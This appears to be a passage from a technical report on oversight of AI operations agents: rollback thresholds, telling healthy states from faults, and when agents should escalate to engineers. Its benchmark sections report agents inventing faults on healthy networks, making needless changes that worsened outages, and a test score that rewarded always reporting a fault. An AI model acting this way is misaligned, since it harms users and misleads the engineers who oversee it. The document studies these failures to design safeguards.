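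On payout night, the cluster may be 85 per cent busy while only 0.02 per cent of payments fail. The anomaly score is 0.87 but the burn rate is 0.2, so the agent leaves the cluster alone. If the payout job slows the service so much that more payments fail, the burn rate rises too. The agent may then roll back when it should pause the job, because a high burn rate shows that users need help but not whether a rollback is the right way to provide it. GitHub's overloaded database was in this position in 2012.

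The method is also unreliable when traffic is low, as it often is overnight. If a service receives ten requests an hour and one fails, the error rate is 10 per cent and the burn rate is 100. That single failure uses 13.9 per cent of the monthly budget. (Google's text gives a burn rate of 1,000, but only 100 fits its other numbers.) Google suggests generating artificial requests to get a clearer signal, or monitoring several related services together. However, artificial requests can hide a fault if they succeed while real ones fail.

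Some harm doesn't appear as failed requests. In the payout illustration, sales could have gone through normally even when version 41 overwrote merchants' balances. An operator therefore also needs to count results that matter to users, such as completed payouts, and include those counts in the trigger.

Google chose these values to decide when to wake an engineer, and a needless call does much less harm than a needless rollback. They are a reasonable starting point for an agent, but an operator would have to check them against past incidents, just as with an anomaly score.

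### One threshold for alerts, another for action

Internal measurements are still useful because they can reveal a problem before users notice it. For example, a disk that is filling up causes no errors until it is full. It therefore makes sense to let a high anomaly score start an investigation, but to require stronger evidence before the agent changes anything.

A similar distinction has long existed in chemical plants. *OperAItor* (2026), which describes AI agents that operate a simulated plant, sets alarms to go off before the plant reaches its protective limits. The alarms inform the agents but don't determine how they respond.

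Evidence from robotics suggests how far apart the two thresholds may need to be. *RESCUE* (2026) tested software that detects when a robot is failing and triggers an intervention. One detector had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5 per cent and an actual rate of 7.25 per cent. Intervening was worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate was below about 1 per cent, so the detector's threshold was far too low for triggering interventions. The right gap for rollbacks will be different, since it depends on how much harm a wrong rollback does compared with waiting.

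The agent needs information besides the anomaly score, such as the job schedule, because a healthy job and a fault that produce the same reading get the same score. Raising the threshold doesn't solve this. In the simple detector above, a fully busy cluster scores just under 0.90, so an agent with a threshold of 0.90 would never act on load. With a threshold of 0.88, it would ignore the payout job at 85 per cent load, but it would also ignore a runaway program that caused the same load, and it would still respond to a healthy job at 90 per cent.

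### When a repair triggers the next repair

Thresholds also have to account for the agent's own actions, which change the measurements. Microsoft's *Flapping in Autoscale* gives the example of software that adds a machine when average processor use exceeds 50 per cent and removes one when it falls below 30. A single machine at 56 per cent triggers an addition. The two machines then run at 28 per cent each, which triggers a removal, and the remaining machine is back at 56. The software could repeat this cycle indefinitely without any change in demand.

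One solution is to leave a wider gap between the values that start and stop a response. In another of Microsoft's examples, software adds a machine at 600 threads (units of work in progress) per machine and removes one below 600. With 1,250 threads, it would alternate between two machines with 625 each and three with 417. If it removes a machine only below 400, it stays at three. *OperAItor* does the same with its alarms, which start at one value and stop only when the measurement has fallen clearly below it. An operations agent might treat an anomaly as starting at 0.75 and ending below 0.60, so that small fluctuations around 0.75 don't look like a series of new faults. But the gap has to be larger than the change the action causes, and it makes the alarm last longer after a real recovery.

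Before removing machines, Microsoft's software also predicts whether it would soon have to add them back. If so, it removes fewer or none. It doesn't make this check before adding machines, because it prioritizes having enough capacity. An operations agent should be similarly cautious about anything that reduces capacity.

A rollback reduces capacity while machines restart. When the payment cluster is 85 per cent busy and restarts one of its 20 machines, the other 19 become 89.5 per cent busy and the anomaly score rises from 0.87 to 0.88. If it restarts four at once, the others become fully busy and the score rises to 0.90. The agent could conclude from the higher score that the fault is getting worse and choose a more drastic repair. The restarted machines' empty caches also put more load on the database, where a second detector may raise an alarm and start another rollback. AWS had this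 kind of feedback loop in October 2025, when removing and restoring healthy equipment overloaded the health checks that had triggered the removals.

A pause after each action gives the measurements time to settle. Microsoft's *Get started with autoscale in Azure* gives a default of five minutes, which may be too short if caches take longer to fill. After any action, each rule waits for its own pause to end, so a rule with a shorter pause can act again before the others. For rollbacks, pausing all automatic changes to the service and to others that depend on it would be safer. A second, genuine fault would then have to wait for an automatic response, so alerts to the on-call engineer should continue during the pause.

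Repairs can also distort the records that operators use to set thresholds. In the base-rate example, 43 of the 47 monthly alarms are random noise. After such an alarm, the chance of another in the next window is only 0.5 per cent, so the alert nearly always clears whatever the agent does. If the agent rolls back each time and counts a cleared alert as a success, almost every alarm will look real in its records, although only 8 per cent are. An operator who trusted those records might even lower the threshold. Engineers should instead judge each alarm by evidence from before the rollback, such as failed requests or an identifiable faulty change.

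## Telling a fault from an unfamiliar but healthy state

Scheduled payouts and a runaway program can produce identical measurements, so an agent can't tell them apart from the measurements alone. It needs information from outside the telemetry, such as the job schedule, to find out why the system looks different. It must also be able to conclude that nothing is wrong, which recent tests suggest agents are bad at.

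### How a healthy system comes to look faulty

A baseline describes past behaviour, so anything the system does infrequently will look abnormal. Suppose the payout job runs on the first of each month and the detector learns from the last 28 days. On 1 April, that window covers 4 to 31 March and contains no payout, so the job looks new again almost every month. Using a full year of data doesn't help much, because payouts take up only 12 of the 365 nights, about 3 per cent, and hardly move the median. Seasonal peaks cause the same problem over a longer cycle, since a shop's busiest day may come only once a year.

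Launches and traffic shifts can also look like failures, as Papapanagiotou and colleagues point out, because measurements contain little information about what users are trying to do. If engineers move users out of a failing region, clusters in the next region become much busier, which means the repair is working. An agent that rolled those clusters back would reduce capacity while users from both regions depended on them. A migration can look alarming too, as GitHub's did in 2012.

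Sometimes the baseline is out of date. The simple detector described earlier had a median of 30 per cent and reached its 0.75 threshold at 54. If a new version raises the normal load to 42 per cent, an ordinary night scores 0.60, and a further rise of 12 points, rather than 24, is enough to start a response. With a 28-day record, the median takes about two weeks to reflect the change. A detector that adapts faster may instead come to treat a slowly worsening fault as normal.

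Missing telemetry can make a healthy service look broken. Suppose a service handles 10,000 payments a minute and two of them fail. If the monitoring system loses the records of the successful payments, it calculates an error rate of 100 per cent from the two that remain. Even an agent that acts only when users appear to be harmed would then respond to an outage that isn't happening.

### Tests on healthy systems

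The most direct evidence comes from *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026), which contains 200 scenarios on eight emulated computer networks that run real routing software on virtual devices. Each scenario begins with a ticket, a written report of a problem. In 80 scenarios, the network has a fault and the ticket describes it accurately. In 48, the network has a fault but the ticket names the wrong device or cause. In the other 72, the network is healthy and the ticket is wrong. For example, one ticket reports that a stable gateway keeps dropping out.

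Tseng and colleagues tested three agents. SADE, which comes with written procedures for different families of faults, and Claude Code, a general coding agent, both used Claude Sonnet 4.6. ReAct, a simple loop of reasoning and tool calls, used GPT-5. Each agent had the same 22 tools and attempted every scenario three times. Another language model graded the answers from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Score, fault with accurate ticket | Score, fault with wrong device / wrong cause | Score, healthy network | Answers that reported a fault in a healthy network | Healthy runs without an answer |
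|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SADE | 0.912 | 0.948 / 0.901 | 0.745 | 24% (51 of 210) | 3% |
| ReAct | 0.941 | 0.931 / 0.850 | 0.848 | 16% (33 of 209) | 3% |
| Claude Code | 0.942 | 0.993 / 0.981 | 0.870 | 11% (21 of 198) | 8% |

The agents handled misleading tickets well as long as there was a real fault. On healthy networks, SADE was right in 74 per cent of runs, ReAct in 81 per cent and Claude Code in 82 per cent, counting missing answers as failures.

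Even the lowest error rate would matter in production. The service in the earlier base-rate example had 43 false alarms and four real faults a month. An agent that wrongly confirmed 11 per cent of those false alarms would still diagnose a healthy system as faulty about five times a month.

The wording of the ticket had a surprisingly large effect. Tseng and colleagues rewrote each false ticket in several ways without changing the network. When a non-technical reporter confidently named a cause, the agents reported a fault in 16 per cent of their answers. That rate rose to 35 per cent when the reporter only suspected the cause, and to 47 per cent when the ticket also left out addresses and device names. Claude Code's rate rose from 7 to 51 and then 74 per cent, and with the vaguest tickets it gave no answer in about half of its runs. An agent can test and refute a definite claim more readily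 than a vague one, which contains nothing to refute. If the same is true of alerts, a bare message that a score has passed its threshold is close to the worst starting point an agent could have.

These networks were healthy and ordinary, so the study tests how agents handle a false report, not how they interpret an unusual load. Interpreting an unusual load may well be harder, because a busy system has more things an agent could blame. The researchers also wrote the tickets themselves, and the agents only had to diagnose the networks, not repair them.

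Earlier evidence supports this but is much more limited. In *AIOpsLab*, Chen, Shetty and colleagues (2025) ran a hotel booking application and a social network, both free of faults, and asked four agents whether they could detect a fault. Only a basic GPT-4 agent with a command shell answered correctly. The other three mistook normal activity, such as the test's artificial traffic, for a fault.

One of the three was Flash, an agent built for cloud operations, which nevertheless scored 100 per cent for detection. The detection percentages are consistent with a total of 13 problems, which is also the number of detection tasks with a fault in the problem list. The score therefore appears to leave out the two healthy cases. If so, an agent that always reported a fault would also have scored 100 per cent. Microsoft's *Leaderboard* still listed Flash at 100 per cent in late 2025.

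Newer results largely supersede these two cases. In 2026, AOI, the system that separates observation from execution, wrongly reported a fault in 5 of 15 runs on healthy systems. FaulT-Bench has about 200 answers per agent and uses much stronger models than GPT-4, though they are no longer the strongest.

### Why agents find faults that aren't there

An agent can mistake an unfamiliar but healthy state for a fault partly because requests are often worded as if a fault exists. The ticket about the stable gateway ends with "Please confirm the fault." When an alert includes an instruction to find the cause of an anomaly, the wording also implies that the anomaly is a problem. It would be better to ask whether anything is wrong and to list "no fault" among the possible answers.

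Agents also seem to lack a rule for when to stop looking. In FaulT-Bench, they generally disproved the reported symptom, then kept searching until they found a harmless peculiarity of the network and presented it as the cause. Every large system has such peculiarities. SADE's written procedures helped it investigate but also gave it more things to find. Its reasoning on healthy networks received the highest grade of the three, 0.933, even though it raised the most false alarms. So an engineer reviewing an agent's request shouldn't take a thorough investigation as proof of a fault.

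In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) observed a similar habit in agents diagnosing cloud systems. They gave agents 90 failures to diagnose, with and without harmless background disturbances, such as an unrelated program that crashes and recovers by itself. The disturbances reduced correct diagnoses for every agent, from 72.6 to 62.6 per cent for Claude Code and from 70.0 to 59.3 per cent for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents treated the first plausible anomaly as the failure, and in several cases they found evidence of the real cause but dismissed it because it didn't fit that explanation. An agent with this habit will misdiagnose a healthy system whenever it finds a plausible anomaly.

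Tests may encourage the habit because agents rarely get credit for answering "nothing is wrong". All 90 SREGym problems contain a fault. AIOpsLab has two healthy cases, but they apparently didn't affect the published scores, so Tseng and colleagues overstate only slightly when they argue that earlier benchmarks always assume a fault. A developer who uses such tests to improve an agent has no reason to teach it restraint, though nobody has yet shown how much of the problem this explains. Some newer tests do better, such as NetX Lab's *Benchmark Methodology*, which includes a score for correctly deciding whether a network is faulty or healthy.

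*SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to real on-call work because it gives agents only a stream of alerts and leaves them to decide whether there is an incident. Each 90-minute run contained about 60 faults, and the best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The result depends heavily on the model. With Kimi K2.5, four methods left users with 24 to 51 per cent more degraded traffic than if nobody had acted, while with GPT-5.6 Luna the same four reduced degraded traffic.

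Methods in that test also earn no credit for leaving a healthy system alone, although they have some opportunity to do so after the last faults end, which should be by about minute 72. In the final ten minutes, two methods, including the top-scoring Keep-agent, were still making at least one change on average each time they ran. Some of those changes may have repaired damage from earlier actions, but others may have been unnecessary.

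Telemetry also contains no explicit record that a fault is absent. *Causely* (2026), a vendor's study of its own diagnostic tool, reports that an agent with only raw telemetry invented an incident on a healthy system. When the tool returned an explicit result of "no active root cause", the agent had grounds to conclude that nothing was wrong. Providing such a result is sensible, but an agent that trusts it will also miss any fault the tool misses.

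Agents appear to do better when someone else has collected the relevant facts. Edge Delta's *Noise Bench* (2026), another vendor's test, provides a batch of alerts with the context a good engineer would look up, and tests whether models can identify which ones should wake a person. GPT-6 Astra scored 0.961 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 0.954. There are only 17 scenarios, and a model scores zero for missing one severe incident, which favours models that raise the alarm when in doubt. Acting when in doubt is reasonable for waking an engineer but not for starting a rollback. Still, the scores suggest that current models can use such context well, so designers should make sure agents collect it.

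### Six checks, in order

An agent can request the information for all six checks at once. Google's AI Alert system does something similar before an engineer sees an alert. It has about two minutes to search monitoring data, logs, recent changes and similar past incidents, and it links each finding to its source. A two-minute search would use a fifth of the ten minutes that Treynor and colleagues' example leaves for a repair.

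The order of the checks matters when the agent interprets the results, because the first checks can fully explain an unusual state, and the agent can use the later ones to judge how far to trust that explanation.

The agent should first check the calendar of jobs and changes. A scheduled job explains the load only if it runs on this cluster, at this time, and normally causes about this much work. If the agent accepted any scheduled job as an explanation, it would miss a fault that began while the job was running. A recent deployment, by contrast, makes a fault more likely. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which code and configuration bugs accounted for 39.5 per cent of severe incidents.

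The second check compares the current reading with readings from the same point in earlier cycles. On a payout night, a load of 85 per cent is far from the previous night's 30 but close to the 83 and 86 of two earlier payout nights. The agent should try daily, weekly, monthly and yearly cycles, since the right one depends on the business. If no earlier cycle is on record, the result is unknown, which isn't evidence of a fault.

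Next, the agent needs a comparison group that the suspected cause doesn't affect. Suppose it suspects version 42, and four of the 20 machines still run version 41. If those four are just as busy, the new version is probably not responsible and a rollback wouldn't help. When every machine runs the same version, the agent can compare programs instead. If one job accounts for 55 points of an 85 per cent load, everything else is using the usual 30. The job may still be faulty, but pausing it would be a smaller remedy than rolling back the cluster.

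The fourth check looks for harm to users. Failed payments are the obvious signal, but monitoring can miss problems that customers notice. Google uses a system called Detectr to collect complaints from social media, support requests and forums. It removes irrelevant posts, groups the rest and reports clusters that look like an outage. Papapanagiotou and colleagues say it has reduced the impact of outages on customers by hundreds of hours in total. They also argue that the effort of complaining filters out noise. The false tickets in FaulT-Bench show how easily one report can mislead an agent, so this argument is more convincing for a cluster of complaints than for a single one. Complaints also arrive late, so their absence in the first few minutes is weak evidence that users are unaffected.

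By the fifth check, the agent knows which of its sources have failed to respond, so it can judge whether its data are complete. A simple measure is the share of expected inputs that arrived and are recent enough to use:

context completeness = usable inputs / expected inputs

Patil's sample log in VentureBeat gives a value of 0.62. She doesn't explain how to calculate it, but an agent with 8 of 13 expected inputs would get the same number after rounding (8 / 13 = 0.615). In her account, the agent never noticed that anything was missing.

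A single percentage can mislead, though. If the five missing inputs are disk temperatures, the agent can probably still judge the situation. If one of them is the job schedule, it can't rule out the most likely harmless explanation, even with the other 12 inputs. Operators should name a few essential inputs, such as the schedule, the deployment history and the count of successful payments, and forbid the agent from rolling back on its own if any of them is missing.

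The measure also doesn't account for inputs that nobody thought to include, so an agent that was never connected to the schedule could have a completeness of 1.0 on payout night. It's equally important to distinguish an empty answer from a failed request, because carelessly written software may return an empty list both when no jobs are running and when the schedule is unavailable.

Finally, the agent should check whether anyone has seen this state before. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) describes a system that finds reports of similar past incidents before the agent takes its first step. The reports include repairs that made matters worse, so that the agent can learn from those too.

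Incident reports are a biased record, however, because engineers rarely write one about a busy night when nothing broke. An agent that searches only past incidents will find only faults that resemble the present state, so operators should also record unusual nights that turned out to be healthy. They should also treat the recorded causes with some caution, because a successful repair doesn't confirm the diagnosis. In the tests by Clark and colleagues, agents still repaired between 22 and 62 per cent of the failures they had diagnosed wrongly.

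### Detecting novelty by disagreement

An agent can also estimate how unfamiliar a state is by comparing predictions from several models that the operator has trained on different samples of past records. The models have learned much the same thing about familiar conditions, so their predictions agree. Their predictions often diverge in unfamiliar conditions because each model has to extrapolate from different examples.

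Suppose five models estimate the probability that the payment cluster has a fault. The figures below are invented. The standard deviation measures how far the estimates spread around their average.

| State | Estimates | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary night | 0.02, 0.03, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Unfamiliar mix of traffic | 0.95, 0.40, 0.70, 0.15, 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
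| First payout night | 0.91, 0.93, 0.92, 0.90, 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.01 |

If the company sends a person every case in which the models' estimates have a standard deviation above 0.15, it will catch the unfamiliar traffic. An agent that used only the average estimate would calculate a 60 per cent chance of a fault and might act on it, even though the estimates vary too widely to be reliable.

The method fails on the first payout night. In last year's records, every night with a load above 80 per cent was a fault, so all five models learned from their samples to treat a load that high as a fault. They therefore confidently mistake the healthy payout night for one. Fifty models trained on those records would agree just as closely, because disagreement can only reveal gaps that differ between models.

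Language models can likewise all lack the same information. If an operator gives five of them the same prompt without the job schedule, they may all diagnose the same fault. Using models from different companies may remove some shared tendencies, but the models would still lack the schedule. Their agreement is more informative if they receive different evidence, such as the schedule for one and the failed payments for another.

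A more direct method is for the agent to search the records for past states that resemble the present one in several measurements at once. The past faults with a load above 80 per cent may also have involved many failed payments, while on payout night almost every payment succeeds. The agent would then find no close match and could report the state as new, even though the five models agreed. But if the records contain only the load, and not the measurements that differ, the agent can't tell payout night from an old fault.

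### Checking the batch job

This table applies the six checks to the payout company at 02:47 on its first payout night since installing the agent. In the middle column, the agent has all 13 expected inputs. In the last column, it has only eight, which may be what Patil's 0.62 means, and the schedule is one of the five missing inputs.

| Check | With all inputs | With 8 of 13 inputs |
|---|---|---|
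| Calendar | The payout job is due to run on this cluster from 02:00 to 04:00 | Unknown |
| Earlier cycles | No earlier payout night on record | No earlier payout night on record |
| Comparison group | The job uses 55 points, and everything else the usual 30 | An unidentified program uses 55 points, and everything else the usual 30 |
| Harm to users | 0.02 per cent of payments fail | 0.02 per cent of payments fail |
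| Completeness | 1.00 | 0.62, with an essential input missing |
| Seen before | No | No |
| Verdict | Probably healthy | Unclear, with no evidence that a rollback would help |

With all its inputs, the agent can explain the load and finds no sign of harm, so it can reasonably report that nothing is wrong. The explanation holds only while the job behaves as expected. If the load is still 85 per cent at 04:30, or payments begin to fail, the agent has to repeat the checks.

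Without the schedule, the agent can't tell whether the program is a legitimate job or a runaway process, because the measurements fit both. But three of the remaining checks still give it reasons not to roll back: users are unharmed, an essential input is missing and the state is new. An agent that followed these checks would probably not have rolled back in Patil's scenario, even if nobody had told it about batch jobs.

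The next morning, an engineer can label the night as healthy and record which job caused the load. The agent can then match the next payout to this one, as long as its records go back far enough.

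## Deciding when the agent acts, asks or waits

Even with complete information, an agent can usually conclude only that a rollback would probably help. Its operators therefore have to decide how likely that must be before the agent may act without asking. The threshold depends on how much harm a wrong rollback would do and how much delay asking would cause.

### The cost rule

Let p be the probability that the rollback is right, meaning that a fault exists and the rollback would end it. A wrong rollback causes W minutes of outage. If the rollback is right but the agent asks a person first, the outage lasts L minutes longer. Assume for now that the person always decides correctly.

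An agent that acts alone does harm only when it is wrong, which costs (1 − p) × W minutes on average. An agent that asks loses time only when the rollback was right, which costs p × L minutes on average. Acting alone is the better choice if

(1 − p) × W < p × L

or, solved for p,

p > W / (W + L)

Patil's rollback caused a four-hour outage, so W, the downtime a wrong rollback adds, is 240 minutes. If the on-call engineer needs five minutes to respond and ten to read the evidence and decide, L, the downtime added by asking first, is 15 minutes. The agent should then act alone only if p, the probability that the rollback is right, exceeds 240 / 255, or 94 per cent, because one wrong rollback adds as much downtime as 16 correct ones save.

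| Outage from a wrong rollback (W) | Delay from asking (L) | Act alone if p exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 240 minutes | 5 minutes | 98% |
| 240 minutes | 15 minutes | 94% |
| 240 minutes | 60 minutes | 80% |
| 5 minutes | 15 minutes | 25% |

If the engineer takes an hour to decide, the threshold falls to 80 per cent. A company whose engineers respond slowly therefore has more reason to let its agent act alone, although it could also try to get faster answers.

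Staging the rollback changes the result much more. Suppose the agent rolls back one machine, watches it for five minutes and reverses the change if anything gets worse. W is then about 5, and the agent may act even when the rollback is more likely to be wrong than right. If the rollback has a 25 per cent chance of being right, the agent makes three mistakes for every success, and those mistakes lose 15 minutes in total, exactly what the success saves. But W is only 5 if the damage appears within five minutes and the reversal undoes it. On payout night, restarting even one machine could interrupt the job. The agent also needs to decide again before it continues to the other 19 machines, because a mistake there could again lose hours.

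If only 8 per cent of alarms are real, as in the base-rate example, an alarm alone doesn't justify even a staged rollback. The value p is the probability that there is a fault and a rollback would repair it, not just the probability of a fault. If an agent is 90 per cent sure that something is broken, but a rollback would repair only half of such faults, p is 45 per cent.

### What the rule leaves out

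The formula measures every loss in minutes of outage. Operators can convert a partial outage into minutes of complete outage, as Treynor and colleagues do, but they can't convert an irreversible loss, such as the deletion of the only copy of a customer's records. They could set W very high, but at 10,000 minutes the threshold is already 99.85 per cent, and hardly any agent has a long enough record to show that it is right that often. It's simpler to require a person's approval for every action with irreversible effects, whatever the value of p.

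Asking also has a cost when nothing is wrong, because someone has to wake up and look. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a close relative of the cost rule in which every question costs the same, whether or not the agent was right. Their threshold is 1 minus the cost of asking divided by the cost of an error. Both costs fit into one formula, where C is the fixed cost of a question:

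p > (W − C) / (W + L)

If a company considers a needless night call as bad as ten minutes of outage, its threshold for letting the agent act without asking falls only from 94 to 90 per cent. The annoyance of being woken is therefore a weak argument for letting an agent risk a four-hour outage.

The rule also covers only acting and asking, although the agent can often learn more by waiting. Suppose p is 50 per cent, W is 240 minutes and L is 15 minutes. Acting loses 120 minutes on average and asking loses 7.5. If a two-minute look at the job schedule would show whether to act, checking it first loses one minute on average. The agent should therefore finish its quick checks before it asks, or call the engineer and run them while it waits for a reply.

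### Whether an agent can judge its own chances

An accurate threshold helps little if the agent's estimate of p is wrong. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in either direction raises the expected loss. For example, an agent that overestimates p by 10 percentage points passes the 94 per cent threshold when the true probability is only 84 per cent. Acting at that point loses an average of 0.16 × 240 = 38 minutes, while asking would have lost 0.84 × 15 = 13 minutes.

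DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also measured how eight language models decide when to ask. Each model made a prediction, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel a booking, and then either acted on it or passed the decision to a person. The prompt stated how accurate such predictions usually were, so the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model asked half the time. This threshold was 53 per cent for GPT-5-mini and 91 per cent for GPT-5-nano, a model from the same family. For two models it was above 100 per cent, meaning they tended to ask however accurate the prediction was. Without the accuracy figure, models overestimated themselves in 66 per cent of the comparisons.

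Telling the models the penalties for wrong answers and for questions helped only a little. If the penalty for a wrong answer is four times that for a question, a model should answer only when it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right. Qwen3.5-9B chose correctly between answering and asking in 62.0 per cent of cases without the penalty information, in 63.9 per cent with it, and in 78.8 per cent when it could also reason at length before choosing. Further training on worked examples made it almost perfect, as long as the prompt included the accuracy. Without that figure, the model made one up, typically between 75 and 85 per cent, and its score dropped to about 84 per cent.

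These tasks are much simpler than handling an outage, and stronger models are now available. Still, operators don't need to rely on a model's sense of its own accuracy, because an ordinary program can apply the cost rule using records of how often similar rollbacks proved right. Without such records, p is unknown and the agent should ask.

### An agent with four choices

Dai, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems*, describe an agent that can carry out a repair, escalate, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing. They give it a budget for mistakes:

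maximise expected reward, while expected false remediations ≤ ε

The agent earns a point for a repair that resolves the incident and nothing for a partial repair or an escalation. It loses points for a repair that fails or makes matters worse. The budget for false remediations, ε, is 10 per cent. During training, a program raises the penalty for them while the agent exceeds the budget and lowers the penalty while the agent stays within it.

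When the agent considers a repair, it estimates three risks:

- Blast radius is the predicted share of services whose health will change noticeably within 60 seconds.
- Irreversibility is 1 minus the predicted chance of undoing the repair in time.
- Uncertainty is the disagreement among five prediction models.

Each risk has its own limit, and the agent rejects a repair that exceeds any of them. Even a reversible repair must therefore stay within the blast radius limit, whereas GuardedAct allows a reversible repair any blast radius. Dai and colleagues illustrate this with two repairs that each have a 70 per cent chance of success. Restarting a database has a blast radius of 0.70 and a reversibility of 0.25, while clearing a cache has a blast radius of 0.10 and a reversibility of 0.98. An agent that considered only expected success would rate the two repairs equally.

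The agent picks the most promising of the remaining repairs, partly by looking at the eight most similar past incidents. It then compares that repair with the estimated benefit of calling a person, which depends on how busy the engineers are, how important the service is and how certain the diagnosis is.

In one trial, a network fault cut off a payment service. The runbook (the written procedure for that type of fault) called for a restart, which could have corrupted payments in progress and disrupted six other services. The agent calculated the restart's irreversibility as 0.59, above the limit of 0.55, so it redirected connections away from the service instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds.

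Dai and colleagues tested the agent on Train Ticket, a demonstration booking system with 41 services. They injected 11 types of fault and recorded 8,320 decisions from 1,664 incidents, using most of them for training and 15 per cent for the final test. These decisions came from a simulated operator that sometimes chose at random.

| Method | Incidents resolved | False remediations | Escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
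| Runbook | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Language model without risk limits | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Agent with a fixed escalation threshold | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full agent | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Incidents that a person resolved after an escalation count as resolved. The full agent made fewer mistakes than the version with a fixed threshold and asked less often. When the researchers adjusted both to escalate about 34 per cent of decisions, the difference grew, with 11.4 per cent false remediations for the full agent and 14.1 per cent for the fixed-threshold version. This is good evidence that which cases an agent escalates matters as well as how many.

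The agent nevertheless exceeded its budget of 10 per cent. It also exceeded a budget of 5 per cent, reaching 7.8 per cent, but stayed within a budget of 20 per cent, reaching 16.2 per cent. Dai and colleagues call the budget a hard requirement but concede that their method gives no formal guarantee. An operator who can tolerate 10 per cent should set a lower budget and measure the result.

It is also unclear whether the 11.2 per cent is a share of all decisions or only of the repairs the agent carried out. If it is a share of all decisions, at least 11.2 / 63.5 = 17.6 per cent of the agent's repairs were wrong, hardly fewer than the runbook's 18.3 per cent. The improvement over the runbook would then come mainly from acting less often. On either reading, fewer than 94 per cent of the agent's repairs were right, so an agent with this record shouldn't act alone where a mistake loses four hours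 and asking takes 15 minutes.

Another concern is that the agent escalates less when engineers are busy. It escalated 27.8 per cent of decisions at a load of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, but only 2.8 per cent at 0.8. The cost rule partly supports this, because busy engineers take longer to answer, which raises L. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when spare capacity is short and a wrong repair does the most harm, so W may rise too. Dai and colleagues don't report how many of the agent's repairs were wrong at high load.

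As with GuardedAct, the average recovery time (126, apparently in seconds) leaves little time for real engineers to respond. If they took five minutes to respond in 36.5 per cent of cases, that alone would add about 110 seconds to the average.

The most important limitation for rollbacks is that every trial began with an injected fault. The agent could choose to do nothing, but it was never tested on a healthy system, where that would have been right. Its list of repairs also didn't let it choose which earlier version to restore. The limit on uncertainty might not help on a first payout night either, because the five models could all agree on the wrong answer.

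### When a person must decide

A rollback agent needs some conditions that always require approval, because its estimates will sometimes be wrong. A reasonable policy would send the decision to a person if any of these apply:

- The rollback may have effects that nobody can fully undo.
- Its predicted blast radius exceeds a fixed limit.
- An essential input, such as the job schedule, is missing.
- The present state doesn't match any on record.
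- Another repair, deployment or migration is in progress on the same services.
- An earlier repair in the same incident has failed.
- Past results don't show that p exceeds the threshold.

If the agent has all its essential inputs, users are unharmed and a scheduled job explains the load, the agent can leave the system alone and include the event in a morning report. It doesn't need to ask for approval because it isn't changing anything.

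The agent shouldn't be the only judge of these conditions. In the downgrade from L3 to L2 that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe, Google's actuation service stops the repair when the situation looks risky and sends an approval request to an engineer, however confident AI Operator is in its diagnosis.

Malik (2026), in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale*, describes a different kind of downgrade, based on the agent's record, in a system for network operations. If the agent fails too often with one category of incident, it loses some of its autonomy for that category. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. A company would do well to combine this with Google's check, which responds to risky moments, because an agent with an excellent record can still encounter a payout job for the first time.

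### What the request should contain

An engineer who has to decide within minutes needs to know what the rollback would do, but some approval requests omit this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports involving agents and users' files, and in 31 of them the request showed a command but not its effects. If a short command starts a long script, a person can't judge the command without knowing what the script contains.

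A good request also makes it easy to disagree. Zhao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations*, recommend separating observed facts from inferences and recommendations, and recording the evidence against each explanation as well as for it. This matters because an agent can write a persuasive diagnosis of a healthy system. At the payout company, an agent without access to the schedule could send this at 02:47:

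- Is anything wrong with the payment cluster? Its load is 85 per cent, against a usual 30, but only 0.02 per cent of payments are failing.
- One unidentified program accounts for 55 points of the load. It could be a scheduled job or a runaway process.
- The job schedule and four other inputs are unavailable, and there is no similar night on record.
- A possible action is to return 20 machines from version 42 to version 41, one at a time. This would interrupt the program. It is unclear whether version 41 can read balances saved by version 42.
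- Without an answer by 02:52, the agent will call the second engineer and leave the cluster unchanged.

Someone who knows about the payout job would probably recognise it from the second line. If the message read only "Anomaly score 0.87, approve rollback?", the same person might well approve the rollback.

The engineer should be able to change the plan as well as accept or reject it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two kinds of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. In one, a person confirms the action, while the other lets them change its details or add information first, for example by limiting a rollback to one machine.

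Preparing the evidence also shortens L. When AI Operator escalates, it posts its whole investigation to Google's incident system so the engineer doesn't have to start again. In a controlled comparison at Google, giving engineers an AI-written hypothesis and suggested checks reduced the time to stop the harm by 10 per cent, a modest gain that doesn't carry the risk of an automatic rollback.

However, the agent should send the basic facts at once and add to them later, rather than delay the call to perfect the message. Anthropic uses its model Claude as the first responder when its internal systems for testing and releasing software fail. Anthropic's *Claude on call* reports that the first analysis appears a median of 14 minutes after an incident opens. If an operations agent waited that long before calling anyone, it would use up nearly all of the 15 minutes in the example.

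### When nobody answers

An approval request that times out must not count as approved, because the agent learns nothing about the system from silence. Glean, a software company, follows this principle in its instructions for building an on-call assistant. If nobody approves a proposal in time, the assistant escalates it. It also rejects approvals from anyone who is neither on call nor the owner of the service.

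The payout company might call a second engineer after five minutes and the head of the team after ten. Meanwhile, the agent can continue its checks and take small steps the team approved in advance, such as adding spare machines. A staged rollback could be one of these steps, but only for releases the team has marked as safe to reverse.

The cost rule can help decide how long to wait. Asking remains the better choice as long as the expected delay is shorter than

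W × (1 − p) / p

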